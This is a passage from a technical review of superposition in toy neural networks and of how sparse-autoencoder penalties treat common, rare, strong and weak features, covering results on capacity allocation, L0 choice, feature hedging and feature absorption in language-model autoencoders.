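Jain infers that uneven densities will most likely always reduce the number of features represented. The comparison isn't controlled well enough to show this, because the post doesn't list the densities and the average number of active features may differ between rows. The post labels the equal-density run as having the lowest sparsity, yet fully dense inputs should give about 20 features and a norm near 4.5. Training failures may also explain some of the missing features in the small network, since Jain shows all eight runs, while Elhage and colleagues kept only the best.

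Guo and colleagues provide better evidence for the same conclusion. They made the frequencies of 10,000 equally important features more uneven while holding the average number of active features fixed. The more uneven the frequencies, the wider the network had to be to represent every feature.

### Why the densest features disappeared

When all features were equally important, Jain's network left out the most frequent ones, and Jain had no explanation for this. Guo and colleagues found that their networks instead represented the more frequent features first. Among the represented features, the more frequent ones occupied more of the space and received less interference.

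In the comments on Jain's post, Jake Ward proposed that the network uses its offset to handle a feature present on nearly every input. Another commenter, mgfcatherall, argued that dense features take up the most room, so leaving one out makes space for several sparser ones. A short calculation shows that the two explanations complement each other.

With an offset set to the feature's average, dropping a feature of density p gives an error of I(p/3 − p²/4), as before, which is the importance multiplied by the variance of the feature's value. If all importances are 1, the error rises with p to a maximum of 0.111 at p = 2/3 and then falls. Dropping a feature that is always active gives an error of 0.083, the same as dropping one that is active a third of the time. The always-active feature still produces an error because its strength varies between 0 and 1, which a constant can't predict.

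Now suppose one dimension is available. Giving it to the always-active feature saves 0.083. Giving it to an opposite pair of features, each active on 20% of inputs, saves 0.100, which is the 0.113 loss from dropping both minus the 0.013 loss on inputs where both are active. The pair is therefore the better choice. Without offsets, the always-active feature would be the better choice, because it would save 0.333 and the pair only 0.120.

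A feature this dense needs a dimension to itself, or it must be left out. The always-active feature can't solve the problem by forming an opposite pair with another feature, because the two would collide whenever the partner was active. For a partner of density q, the loss would be q/3, slightly more than the loss of q/3 − q²/4 from leaving the partner out.

The same formula explains Guo and colleagues' result. Their features were all rare. In one setting, even the most frequent was active on only about 0.5% of inputs. At such densities the p² term is negligible, so dropping a feature increases the loss more the more often the feature occurs. Jain's result depends on features being active on a large share of inputs. They probably were, but the density values needed to confirm this are missing.

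Jain replied to Ward that the densest features had not disappeared in the runs where importance varied. The calculation can explain this when the densest features are also the most important, because importance multiplies the saving. But when they are the least important, the network should drop them even more readily by the same calculation, which doesn't fit Jain's observation.

### Capacity as a budget

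*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account. It treats the hidden dimensions as a limited resource that training divides among the features. Feature i's share, called its capacity Cᵢ, is the same quantity as the dimensionality Dᵢ.

At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't reduce the loss. A little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. It would reduce the loss by more for a dedicated feature, even one that already has a full dimension, and by less for a dropped feature, even though that feature has no capacity yet. This argument requires that extra capacity never raises the loss and that each way of dividing the total capacity can be achieved by some set of weights, but the features don't have to be equally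 dense.

Features share dimensions when each unit of capacity added to a feature brings a smaller gain than the last, because it is then better to spread capacity over many features. If each added unit brings a larger gain, it is better to give some features a full dimension and the others nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues work this out for the quadratic model mentioned earlier, in which the network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean zero and the same distribution. Their kurtosis κ is the fourth-power ratio that has to exceed 3 for features to share. A feature with capacity C gains from a little more capacity at the rate

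2[(κ − 1)v / ((κ − 3)C + 2)]²

The threshold is 3 because above it the denominator grows with C, so the gain diminishes and sharing is worthwhile. Below 3 the gain increases, and at exactly 3 it is constant.

Let t be the importance above which a feature gets a full dimension. A feature is dropped if its importance is below 2t/(κ − 1), and shares if it lies in between. With κ = 1.8/p, as before for evenly spread values, the range in which features share widens quickly as density falls:

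| Density | Kurtosis | Features share if their importance is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | No range |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.40t and t |
| 0.05 | 36 | 0.06t and t |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.01t and t |

Suppose a model has three dimensions for six features, five of which have an importance of 1. At a density of 0.05, the sixth feature gets its own dimension if its importance is at least 2.3 and isn't represented if its importance is below about 0.09. At a density of 0.6, it isn't represented if its importance is below 1 and gets its own dimension if its importance is above 1.

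In this model, a feature that is important enough always gets its own dimension, however sparse the inputs. In the six-feature example, an importance of 2.5 is enough at any density. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the ReLU model on six features in three dimensions, however, a feature could still share a dimension even if it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This didn't happen with five dimensions, because they need only one opposite pair to hold six features, and two unimportant features can form it. Three dimensions need three pairs, so the most important feature has to be in one of them.

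The ReLU model also divides capacity less freely than the budget argument requires. It tends to represent features in opposite pairs, which keeps a feature's capacity close to one half over a wide range of importance and sparsity values. In the quadratic model, by contrast, capacity changes smoothly from 0 to 1.

The threshold of 3 is harder to apply to features with different densities, because its derivation assumes that all features have the same distribution. Shi and colleagues also warn that the threshold depends on features having mean zero and on the particular objective. The principle of equal gains is safer to generalise. It fits Jain's experiment, where dense features gained little from part of a dimension and so had to compete for a whole one.

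### Features that occur together or apart

All of these calculations assume that features are independent. If they aren't, the chance that both are active is no longer p₁p₂. Guo and colleagues write the cost of an opposite pair using this joint probability directly, and the same substitution in the two-feature rule gives a more general condition. Sharing beats dropping feature 2 when

P(feature 1 active, given that feature 2 is active) < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂)

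When two features could share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, how often they are active together matters more than how often each is active overall. Features that never occur together can share a dimension without interference, even if each is active on half of all inputs. This arrangement has no benefit if the features always occur together.

*Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post, tests whether features also share dimensions more readily when they matter on different inputs. Its author trained a network with 20 independent features in 10 dimensions. Ten features counted towards the loss only when the input was labelled a comedy, and the other ten only when it was labelled a tragedy. The features shared dimensions no more readily than with fixed importance. A feature that doesn't matter on a given input still interferes if it is active. When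 the author set the irrelevant features to zero, features from the two groups shared dimensions and the loss was lower. A network that can tell comedies from tragedies might therefore do better to represent "repetition in a comedy" than repetition in general.

Density also affects whether features that occur together merge. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on three pairs of such features. When inputs were very sparse, the features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As density rose, the two features in each pair gradually merged.

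Interference is always harmful in these experiments, but Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can also be useful. They trained the ReLU model on real text, using 10,000 common words as features. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The words differed in frequency and were correlated in many ways, unlike the isolated pairs used in 2022. "Christmas" is more likely to be present if "December" is, so an overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and seasonal words lay near the months they occur with.

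Whether a network uses correlations this way depends on how many dimensions it has. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a ring, the ReLU network arranged the features in the same ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. In the word model, related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800.

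Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, brought the clusters back. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each represented feature to have a vector of length about one, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. A projection onto the main patterns of correlation needs a total of only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the total is 200 instead of 10,000. The squared norm of W counts features reasonably well when they are independent, but it would leave out most of the words that such a network can partly reconstruct.

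Words in these clusters share dimensions because other words help to predict them, so the clusters are weak evidence of how important or rare the words are. Correlations also make it easier to predict which features end up together. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the arrangements of six classes in two dimensions across ten training runs. The angles between particular classes had an average correlation between runs of 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when correlations extended across all the inputs.

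## What does a sparsity penalty do to strong, weak, common and rare features?

After a network has divided its dimensions among features, a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations selects further among those features. The sparsity penalty's effect on a single latent, considered on its own, can be derived with a few lines of algebra. The formulas assume an idealised autoencoder, and measurements on trained autoencoders only partly agree with them.

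### L1 subtracts, L0 selects

Suppose a latent's direction has length one and is perpendicular to every other latent's direction. Let a be the amount of that direction in the activation vector, and z the latent's activation. No other latent affects the error along this direction, so under an L1 penalty this latent's part of the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

The slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. Activations can't be negative, so the best value is

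z = max(0, a − λ/2)

The sparsity penalty reduces each activation by λ/2 and sets any activation smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.4, a strong activation of 1.0 becomes 0.8, losing a fifth of its size, while a weaker one of 0.3 becomes 0.1, losing two thirds. An activation of 0.15 becomes 0.

An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss if the latent is active, however strongly. The total loss is λ if the latent is on, since the best z is then a itself, and a² if it is off. The autoencoder therefore keeps the whole activation if a² exceeds λ and drops it otherwise. L1 applies λ to each unit of activation and L0 applies it to each active latent, so equal values of λ are not equally strict. At λ = 0.4, L0 would remove everything below 0.63. To match the L1 cut-off of 0.2, it needs λ = 0.04, which leaves 1.0 and 0.3 unchanged and removes 0.15.

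Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, designed gated autoencoders to avoid the shrinkage L1 causes. In their standard autoencoders, this shrinkage got worse as λ rose. They found that scaling the activations back up after training doesn't fully correct the problem, because L1 can also lead the autoencoder to learn worse directions.

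### Why density drops out

If a feature has activation a on a share p of inputs (its density), the average loss under L1 is p[(a − z)² + λz]. The density multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on the best z. L1 therefore shrinks the activation by λ/2 whether the feature is present in half of all text or once in a million words. Density cancels under L0 too, because dropping the feature adds pa² to the average loss and keeping it adds pλ.

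The thresholds of a JumpReLU autoencoder behave the same way. *Jumping Ahead* derives the rate at which the average loss changes as a latent's threshold θ moves. This rate equals how often the encoder's output falls close to θ, multiplied by the difference between the average error that the latent removes at the threshold and λ. That frequency therefore affects how fast the threshold moves during training, but not where it settles. In the ideal case where the latents' directions are perpendicular and have length one, every threshold settles at θ² = λ, even though the design allows a different one for each latent.

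*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a blog post, derives the L1 result and compares it with autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. At every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original vectors. The author then gave each latent an adjustable scale factor, trained these factors and retrained the decoder without the penalty, and kept the encoder fixed. This should enlarge the latents that L1 had shrunk.

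In the layer the post analyses, weak latents grew by a larger factor than strong ones, as the derivation predicts (the correlation between the growth factor and the logarithm of activation strength was −0.71). The absolute increase was almost uncorrelated with strength (−0.08), but the correlation was 0.38 after controlling for frequency. Frequent latents also grew by a larger factor than rare ones, although frequency should not have mattered. The correlation between frequency and the growth factor was 0.79, and 0.65 after controlling for strength.

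The post doesn't explain this. False activations may be a cause, because the post also suggests that interference from other features accounts for a larger share of a rare latent's activations. If all of a latent's activations are equally large and a share q of them are false, the scale factor that minimises squared error is 1 − q times what it would be without false activations. Retraining would then enlarge rare latents less even if L1 had shrunk every latent by the same amount. The correlations alone aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

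### Importance as a discount on the penalty

Weighting a latent's squared error by an importance I, as the toy models do for features, gives

I(a − z)² + λz

Dividing the whole expression by I doesn't move its minimum, so the best z is also the one that minimises

(a − z)² + (λ/I)z

Weighting a feature's error by its importance I therefore has the same effect on its activation as dividing its penalty by I. L1 subtracts λ/(2I) from the activation, and L0 keeps the activation if a² exceeds λ/I. With λ = 0.4 and an importance of 4, L1 reduces an activation of 0.15 to 0.10 instead of removing it. If all the directions are perpendicular, each latent can be solved separately, and setting λᵢ = λ/Iᵢ accounts for importance exactly.

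This is no longer exact when directions overlap. Take two latents whose directions match those of two features and have an overlap c = d₁·d₂. The squared error is

(a₁ − z₁)² + (a₂ − z₂)² + 2c(a₁ − z₁)(a₂ − z₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the features' true activations. The last term involves both features, so a weight on one feature's error and a discount on its penalty are no longer the same change. If the latents have separate L1 penalties λ₁ and λ₂ and both are active, latent 1 falls short of its true value by

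(λ₁ − cλ₂) / (2(1 − c²))

Suppose feature 1 has an importance of 4 and feature 2 an importance of 1, so λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.4. If their directions are perpendicular, the latents fall short of their true values by 0.05 and 0.2. If the directions overlap by 0.5, latent 1 is 0.07 above its true value and latent 2 is 0.23 below. The penalty on latent 1 is so much smaller that the autoencoder uses it to represent part of feature 2.

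Latent 1 can switch on even when feature 1 is absent. Whenever λ₁ is less than cλ₂, the loss on an input containing only feature 2 is lowest with latent 1 switched on. At an overlap of 0.5, this happens once feature 1 is more than twice as important as feature 2, and at an overlap of 0.1, once it is more than ten times as important. A large discount can therefore make an important feature's latent less reliable, because the latent starts to respond to overlapping features.

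### Unequal penalties in statistics

Statisticians have long used unequal L1 penalties. The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, which selects a few variables by setting many coefficients to zero. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) proved that the lasso can keep selecting the wrong variables even with unlimited data, if relevant and irrelevant variables are correlated in certain ways.

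Zou's remedy, the adaptive lasso, starts with an ordinary estimate of each coefficient, then weights that coefficient's penalty by 1/|estimate|^γ, where γ is positive. As the amount of data grows, the weights on irrelevant variables increase without limit, while those on relevant variables converge to constants. With a suitable λ, the method selects exactly the right variables with a probability approaching one and, in the limit, estimates their coefficients as accurately as if the right variables had been known in advance.

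Zou computes the result by dividing each variable by its weight, running an ordinary lasso and converting the coefficients back. Lengthening a decoder column is the equivalent step in an autoencoder, and it lowers that latent's L1 penalty. The usual rule of unit-length columns therefore also keeps the penalty equal across latents.

Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, arrived at similar weights while recovering sparse signals from fewer measurements than unknowns. They solve the problem with equal weights, set each weight to 1/(|x| + ε), where x is the coefficient just found and ε is a small constant, and repeat with the new weights. One example used 256 measurements of a signal with 512 entries, 130 of them nonzero. Ordinary L1 missed 15 of the nonzero entries and gave nonzero values to 141 entries that were zero. One round of reweighting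 reduced these errors to 6 and 132, and a second recovered the signal perfectly.

For a single latent, setting each penalty to λ/a has an effect between those of L1 and L0. In this comparison all three penalties have the same cut-off of 0.2:

| True activation | L1 (λ = 0.4) | L1 weighted by 1/a (λ = 0.08) | L0 (λ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
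| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L1 penalizes large coefficients more than small ones. Candès and colleagues weighted it to correct this and bring it closer to the L0 penalty, which they call "more democratic". Their unequal weights make the penalty on each active coefficient roughly equal. This is a good reason to weight an L1 penalty, but it gives no reason to penalize some latents more than others under L0.

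*Adaptive Lasso for Cox's proportional hazards model* applies Zou's method to survival data and describes it as penalizing unimportant variables more than important ones. That description suits regression, where a coefficient measures a variable's effect on the outcome, but a latent's activation measures only how much of the activation vector the latent accounts for. The imaginary second-half feature would look important if judged by its activation of 4, even though it has almost no effect on the next token.

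Regression also has one coefficient per variable, whereas a latent has a new activation on every input. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes autoencoders trained with adaptive penalty weights, each based on the latent's average activation over recent batches. The Django feature averages 0.001 over all tokens and the second-half feature averages 2. With the paper's exponent of 0.5, the Django latent's penalty would be about 45 times as high as the second-half latent's, before applying the paper's limits on the weights. An average can't distinguish a rare, strong feature from a common, weak one.

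### The best threshold for a feature of known density

Density cancelled out of the earlier calculations because they treated everything along a latent's direction as worth reconstructing. In superposition, some of what lies along that direction is interference from other features. A moderate value is more likely to be interference when the latent's own feature is rare, so the best threshold depends on density.

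Suppose a feature always has size g when present, and is present on a share p of inputs. The reading r is g plus noise when the feature is present and noise alone when it is absent, where the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the feature is more likely present than absent if

p·exp(−(r − g)²/2σ²) > (1 − p)·exp(−r²/2σ²)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

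r² − (r − g)² > 2σ² ln((1 − p)/p)

The left side is the amount by which the squared error falls when the latent switches on at size g. The rule is therefore an L0 penalty with a separate price for each latent:

λᵢ = 2σ² ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

*Sparsity Pattern Recovery in Bernoulli-Gaussian Signal Model* (Som and Potter, 2010) derives the same penalty, ln((1 − p)/p) for each active coefficient, for finding the most probable set of active coefficients in a noisy signal. The factor 2σ² only converts this penalty to the units of squared error. The paper's model gives every coefficient the same density, but the formula extends to unequal densities if features occur independently.

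The best penalty is 4.4σ² at a density of 0.1 and 13.8σ² at a density of 0.001. A hundredfold drop in density only about triples the penalty, because the penalty depends on density through a logarithm. Noise has a larger effect, since doubling σ quadruples the penalty. Interference could therefore matter more than density if it varies widely between latents.

For a feature of size 5σ, the latent should switch on at a reading of 2.9σ if the feature's density is 0.1 and at 3.9σ if it is 0.001. If the rare feature's latent had the lower threshold, about 63% of its activations would be false, because the feature is absent from so many inputs that even a small error rate produces many false activations. The higher threshold would reduce this to about 6%, but the latent would miss 13% of the feature's occurrences instead of 2%.

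Using a single λ for all latents therefore assumes that all features are equally common, if their noise is equal. For densities from one half down to one in a million, the formula gives penalties from 0 to 27.6σ². Above one half, the penalty is negative, so the latent should stay on unless the reading gives enough evidence against it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) presents this Bayesian interpretation of sparse coding, in which the penalty represents prior beliefs about the activations. According to *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025), designs that fix the number of active latents replace these beliefs with a constant L0 penalty set externally.

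The ratio of three depends on knowing the feature's size. *Asymptotic Bayes-optimality under sparsity of some multiple testing procedures* (Bogdan, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2011) treats the case where the size varies between occurrences, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The threshold then includes an additional term, ln(1 + τ²/σ²), which is the same at every density. If τ is 10σ, the squared reading r² must exceed 9.1σ² at a density of 0.1 and 18.6σ² at 0.001, so the rarer feature's threshold is only about twice as high.

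### Misses and false alarms

So far, a miss and a false alarm have counted equally. Bogdan and colleagues give them separate costs. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the best penalty for a feature of known size becomes

λᵢ = 2σ² ln( ((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) × (Fᵢ/Mᵢ) )

The odds against a feature being present are 9 to 1 if its density is 0.1 and 999 to 1 if its density is 0.001. For two such features with equal size and noise to have the same threshold, the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm must be 999/9 = 111 times as large for the rarer feature.

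Importance has a weaker effect in this formula than in the weighted reconstruction error. At a density of 0.001, weighting a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm lowers the penalty by one third, from 13.8σ² to 9.2σ². An error weight of 10 would lower it by nine tenths. The error weight sets the value of reconstruction relative to a given penalty on active latents, whereas Bayes' rule derives the penalty from the chance that an activation is false.

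For a rare feature, 1 − p is almost 1, so the penalty depends on the product pM. If M is the rise in the model's loss when the feature is missing, pM is that rise averaged over all text, or the feature's average causal importance. Two rare features with the same average importance, equal noise and equally harmful false alarms should have the same penalty, even if their densities differ.

In the earlier example, the odds against the Django feature being active are 9,999 to 1, while the odds against the second-half feature are even. But removing the Django feature does 23,000 times as much damage per active token, which more than offsets its rarity. Its penalty should therefore be slightly lower, if false alarms do equal damage for both features.

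That last condition is doubtful. When the language model runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction, a false Django activation could make the model more likely to write "django" in the wrong place, while a false second-half activation would have almost no effect. A feature with a strong effect on the output is likely to do harm both when it is missing and when it appears by mistake. If these two harms rise in proportion, they cancel in the formula and only density and noise remain.

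The formula also needs quantities that are unknown in advance, which is why Bogdan and colleagues call their version an oracle. They prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, performs nearly as well as the oracle when signals are rare, without needing their frequency as an input. The procedure is designed to keep the share of false alarms among all detections below a chosen level. The best level depends on how serious false alarms are relative to missed signals, but hardly on how common the signals are. By analogy, an autoencoder could be trained to have the same share of false activations in every latent, instead of applying the same penalty to every latent. But the procedure requires the distribution of readings when the signal is absent, which is unknown for a language model's features.

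A JumpReLU autoencoder may make part of this adjustment even with equal penalties. When a latent's reading is at the threshold θ, switching it on removes θ² from the squared error if its feature is present, but adds θ² if the reading comes entirely from interference that other latents have already accounted for. If π is the probability that the feature is present at that reading, switching the latent on reduces the squared error by θ²(2π − 1) on average, and the threshold settles where this reduction equals λ. Rarer features have a lower π, so their thresholds end up higher. This derivation assumes the other latents reconstruct their own features perfectly.

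### Competition for latents

Density also matters in a way that has nothing to do with noise. If there are more features than latents, some features get no latent at all, and the average loss is lowest when the latents go to the features that reduce it most. Without a latent, a feature adds its reconstruction share, pa², to the average loss. With one, it adds p(λa − λ²/4) under L1 or pλ under L0, provided it is above the cut-off. For perpendicular features, the average saving is therefore

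L1: p(a − λ/2)²

L0: p(a² − λ)

Density cancels when the autoencoder sets an activation, but not when features compete for a latent.

| Feature | Activation | Density | Average saving, L1 (λ = 0.4) | Average saving, L0 (λ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, common | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.096 |
| Weak, common | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Strong, rare | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.00064 | 0.00096 |
| Weak, rare | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

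Under both penalties, the weak, common feature gets a latent before the strong, rare one. The gap is smaller under L1, which shrinks the weak feature so much that a latent for it helps little.

Rare features also compete for latents with finer versions of common ones. Suppose the strong, common feature has two variants with slightly different directions, and a single latent for both leaves a squared error of 0.05 whenever either is active. Under L0, giving each variant its own latent lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, five times as much as adding a latent for the strong, rare feature. Adding latents may therefore split common features before it represents rare ones. This analysis assumes that the correct directions are available, but *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that too tight a limit on the number of active latents distorts them.

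When latents are scarce, weighting a feature's error is no longer equivalent to reducing its penalty. Both give the same activation once the feature has a latent, but the error weight I also multiplies how much the latent reduces the loss, which becomes pI(a − λ/(2I))². Under L1, removing the strong, rare feature's penalty increases this reduction from 0.00064 to 0.001, which only ties with the weak, common feature. An error weight of 2 increases it to 0.0016 and puts the strong, rare feature ahead.

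The difference is much larger for the Django and second-half features. With λ = 0.4 and no offset, a latent for the second-half feature reduces the loss by 7.2 on average, and one for the Django feature reduces it by 0.0096. Without the penalty, the Django latent would still reduce the loss by only 0.01. The Django feature would need an error weight of about 720 to get a latent ahead of the second-half feature.

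## What goes wrong when the overall sparsity level is badly set?

The comparison of features competing for latents assumed that every latent already points in the right direction. But an autoencoder has to learn those directions under the same limit on active latents (L0). *Sparse but Wrong* argues that this limit has a correct value, and that an autoencoder forced below it learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat the limit as a free choice between a lower L0, which makes the result easier to read, and a higher one, which improves the reconstruction.

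### Correlated features leak into each other's latents

The paper's smallest experiment uses artificial activations with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovers all five directions exactly.

The second autoencoder has an L0 of 1.8 and starts from the correct solution, but training moves it away. The latents for features 1 to 4 each pick up some of feature 0's direction, but none of each other's. If feature 0 instead tends to be absent when the others are present, these latents pick up a negative amount of its direction. An unlucky starting point can't explain this, so the loss itself must be lower for the wrong directions.

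A short calculation shows why. Take the extreme case in which feature 0 has no latent at all. The autoencoder can still partly predict it from feature 1's latent, by adding some of feature 0's direction to that latent. If both features have size 1 when active, the best amount to add is

c = P(feature 0 active, given that feature 1 is active) − P(feature 0 active, given that feature 1 is inactive)

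Suppose both densities are 0.4, and feature 0 is active on 60% of the inputs that contain feature 1 and 27% of the others. Then c is 0.33, and the average squared error along feature 0's direction falls from 0.24 to 0.21. If feature 0 is instead active on only 20% of the inputs that contain feature 1, c is −0.33 and the error falls by the same amount. If the features are independent, c is zero.

The same gain is available on inputs where feature 0 has a latent but the sparsity limit keeps it off. When both latents are on, feature 0's latent can activate less strongly to compensate for the extra component.

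Negative correlations may be most harmful in a language model, because most topics are unrelated. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

An autoencoder with fewer latents than the language model has features can merge features together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) call this feature hedging, and they find it both in toy models and in autoencoders trained on language models. The reconstruction error causes it, and it gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower. They suspect that it is one of the main reasons sparse autoencoders do worse than classifiers trained with labels. Setting L0 too low has a similar effect, but the shortage is of latents active on each input rather than of latents overall.

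Shi and colleagues caution that the network under study may itself have merged correlated features, as the toy networks did when they lacked capacity. A merged latent would then describe the network correctly, even though it doesn't match a person's list of features.

### Why reconstruction plots reward the wrong dictionary

A larger experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 randomly correlated features, of which 11 are active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learns every feature. At 18, it mixes some features but still learns many correctly. At 5, every latent mixes features, and the latents for the most common features are the worst affected.

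Because the true features are known, the paper also builds the correct autoencoder by hand and gives it the same limit of 5. The correct autoencoder has a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one has 2.73. At limits of 1 and 2, the trained autoencoder explains more than twice as much of the variance as the correct one, but its latents barely resemble the true features.

Papers that propose a new design usually plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the design with the better reconstruction at each L0. Below the true L0, this comparison would lead researchers to reject a perfect dictionary. If an input has eleven active features and the autoencoder can use only five latents, an autoencoder with the correct dictionary loses the other six features completely. The trained autoencoder reconstructs the input better because it partly recovers those six by predicting them from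 the five.

One autoencoder design can also reconstruct activations better than another while its latents match the true features less well. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial activations in which thousands of known features form hierarchies and correlate with each other. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, had the best reconstruction. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train several nested dictionaries at once, scored best on measures of how well the latents matched the true features.

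### A test for too low a limit

A language model's true features are unknown, so *Sparse but Wrong* looks in the dictionary itself for signs that latents mix features. Most features are absent on any given input. If each latent's direction contains only one feature, most latents' projections (the activation vector's components along their directions) should therefore be close to zero. The projections will spread out if each direction mixes many features, because some of those features will be present.

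The test takes a batch of b activation vectors, subtracts the offset and projects each one onto all h decoder columns. It then sorts the b × h results in descending order and takes the value at position n × b, which is roughly the nth largest projection on a typical input. A lower value means less mixing. The number n must be well above any plausible L0, so that the value comes from latents that should be inactive. Setting n to about half the number of latents works well.

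In the 50-feature experiment, this score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both values of n that the paper plots. The average absolute cosine similarity between decoder columns was also lowest there. However, the experiment's features were perpendicular. In a language model with superposition, even correct directions overlap, so the projections would not shrink to zero at any L0.

The paper then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, at many values of L0. It compared the score with results on over 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a named concept from a few selected latents. In both models, the score jumped once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best when L0 was just above that value.

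The minimum of the score was a less reliable guide than the start of the jump. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the score kept falling slightly as L0 rose past the probing peak. In layer 12, the minimum for BatchTopK autoencoders was at an L0 between 200 and 250, close to the probing peak.

Different latents may need different sparsity penalties. In layer 12, most projections lay even closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group of projections was very large. The paper suggests that 750 may be too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK autoencoders at probing when L0 was high. Their thresholds also varied more as L0 rose, which is consistent with latents needing different limits. However, the two designs also differ in other ways during training, so this comparison doesn't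 isolate the effect of the thresholds.

### How a specific latent takes over from a general one

A well-chosen L0 doesn't prevent feature absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered absorption while studying how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letters of words, and described it in *A is for Absorption*. It occurs when one feature is active only if another is. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a "short" feature is never active without a "starts with S" feature.

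Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and size 1. The natural dictionary has a latent for each, and on the word "short" both are active. An alternative dictionary changes two things:

1. The "short" latent points halfway between the two directions, so it supplies both features at once.
2. The "starts with S" latent stays off on the word "short" and works normally on every other S-word.

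Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. On "short", the first uses two active latents with a total activation of 2, while the second uses one latent with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The second therefore has a lower penalty under both L0 and L1 for any positive λ. Someone who looks at the inputs that activate its general latent sees only words starting with S and has no sign that "short" is missing.

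In a toy test with four features in 50 dimensions, an L1 autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent. When a feature active on 5% of inputs occurred only alongside one active on 25%, the autoencoder learned one latent for the two features together and another for the more common feature alone. It still represented the other two features correctly. The four directions were perpendicular, so this absorption doesn't require superposition.

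The team found the same pattern in an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained by Google DeepMind. Latent 6510 in layer 3 detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of activations that are correct, with recall, the share of cases found. Latent 6510 doesn't activate on the word "short", but latent 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", does. Latent 1085 is a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

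To check whether the language model uses this contribution, the team prompted it for the word's first letter and removed latents one at a time. Removing latent 1085 affected the answer by far the most. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of that latent, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect.

At low L0, the first-letter latents were precise but missed many words, while at high L0 they found more words but also responded to wrong ones. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder the team tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues report that the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity. They also note that the measurement relies on three thresholds set by hand and covers only first letters. Hedging gets worse in narrower autoencoders, so changing the width to reduce absorption can increase hedging, and vice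 versa.

### Which features suffer most

Absorption damages the general feature, which is by definition at least as common as the specific one, so common features might suffer more. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty against absorption that acts more weakly on features that seldom appear in a batch. They were therefore concerned that rare features might fare worse, and compared each letter's frequency with its absorption rate in a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. Over the 26 letters, the Pearson correlation was 0.30 (p = 0.135) and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.40 (p = 0.041). Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1.

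The Pearson correlation of 0.30 is weak evidence that absorption affects common letters slightly more. Frequency accounts for about 9% of the variation between letters. It may not be the direct cause, because a common letter also begins more words, each of which may have its own latent that fires instead of the letter's general latent.

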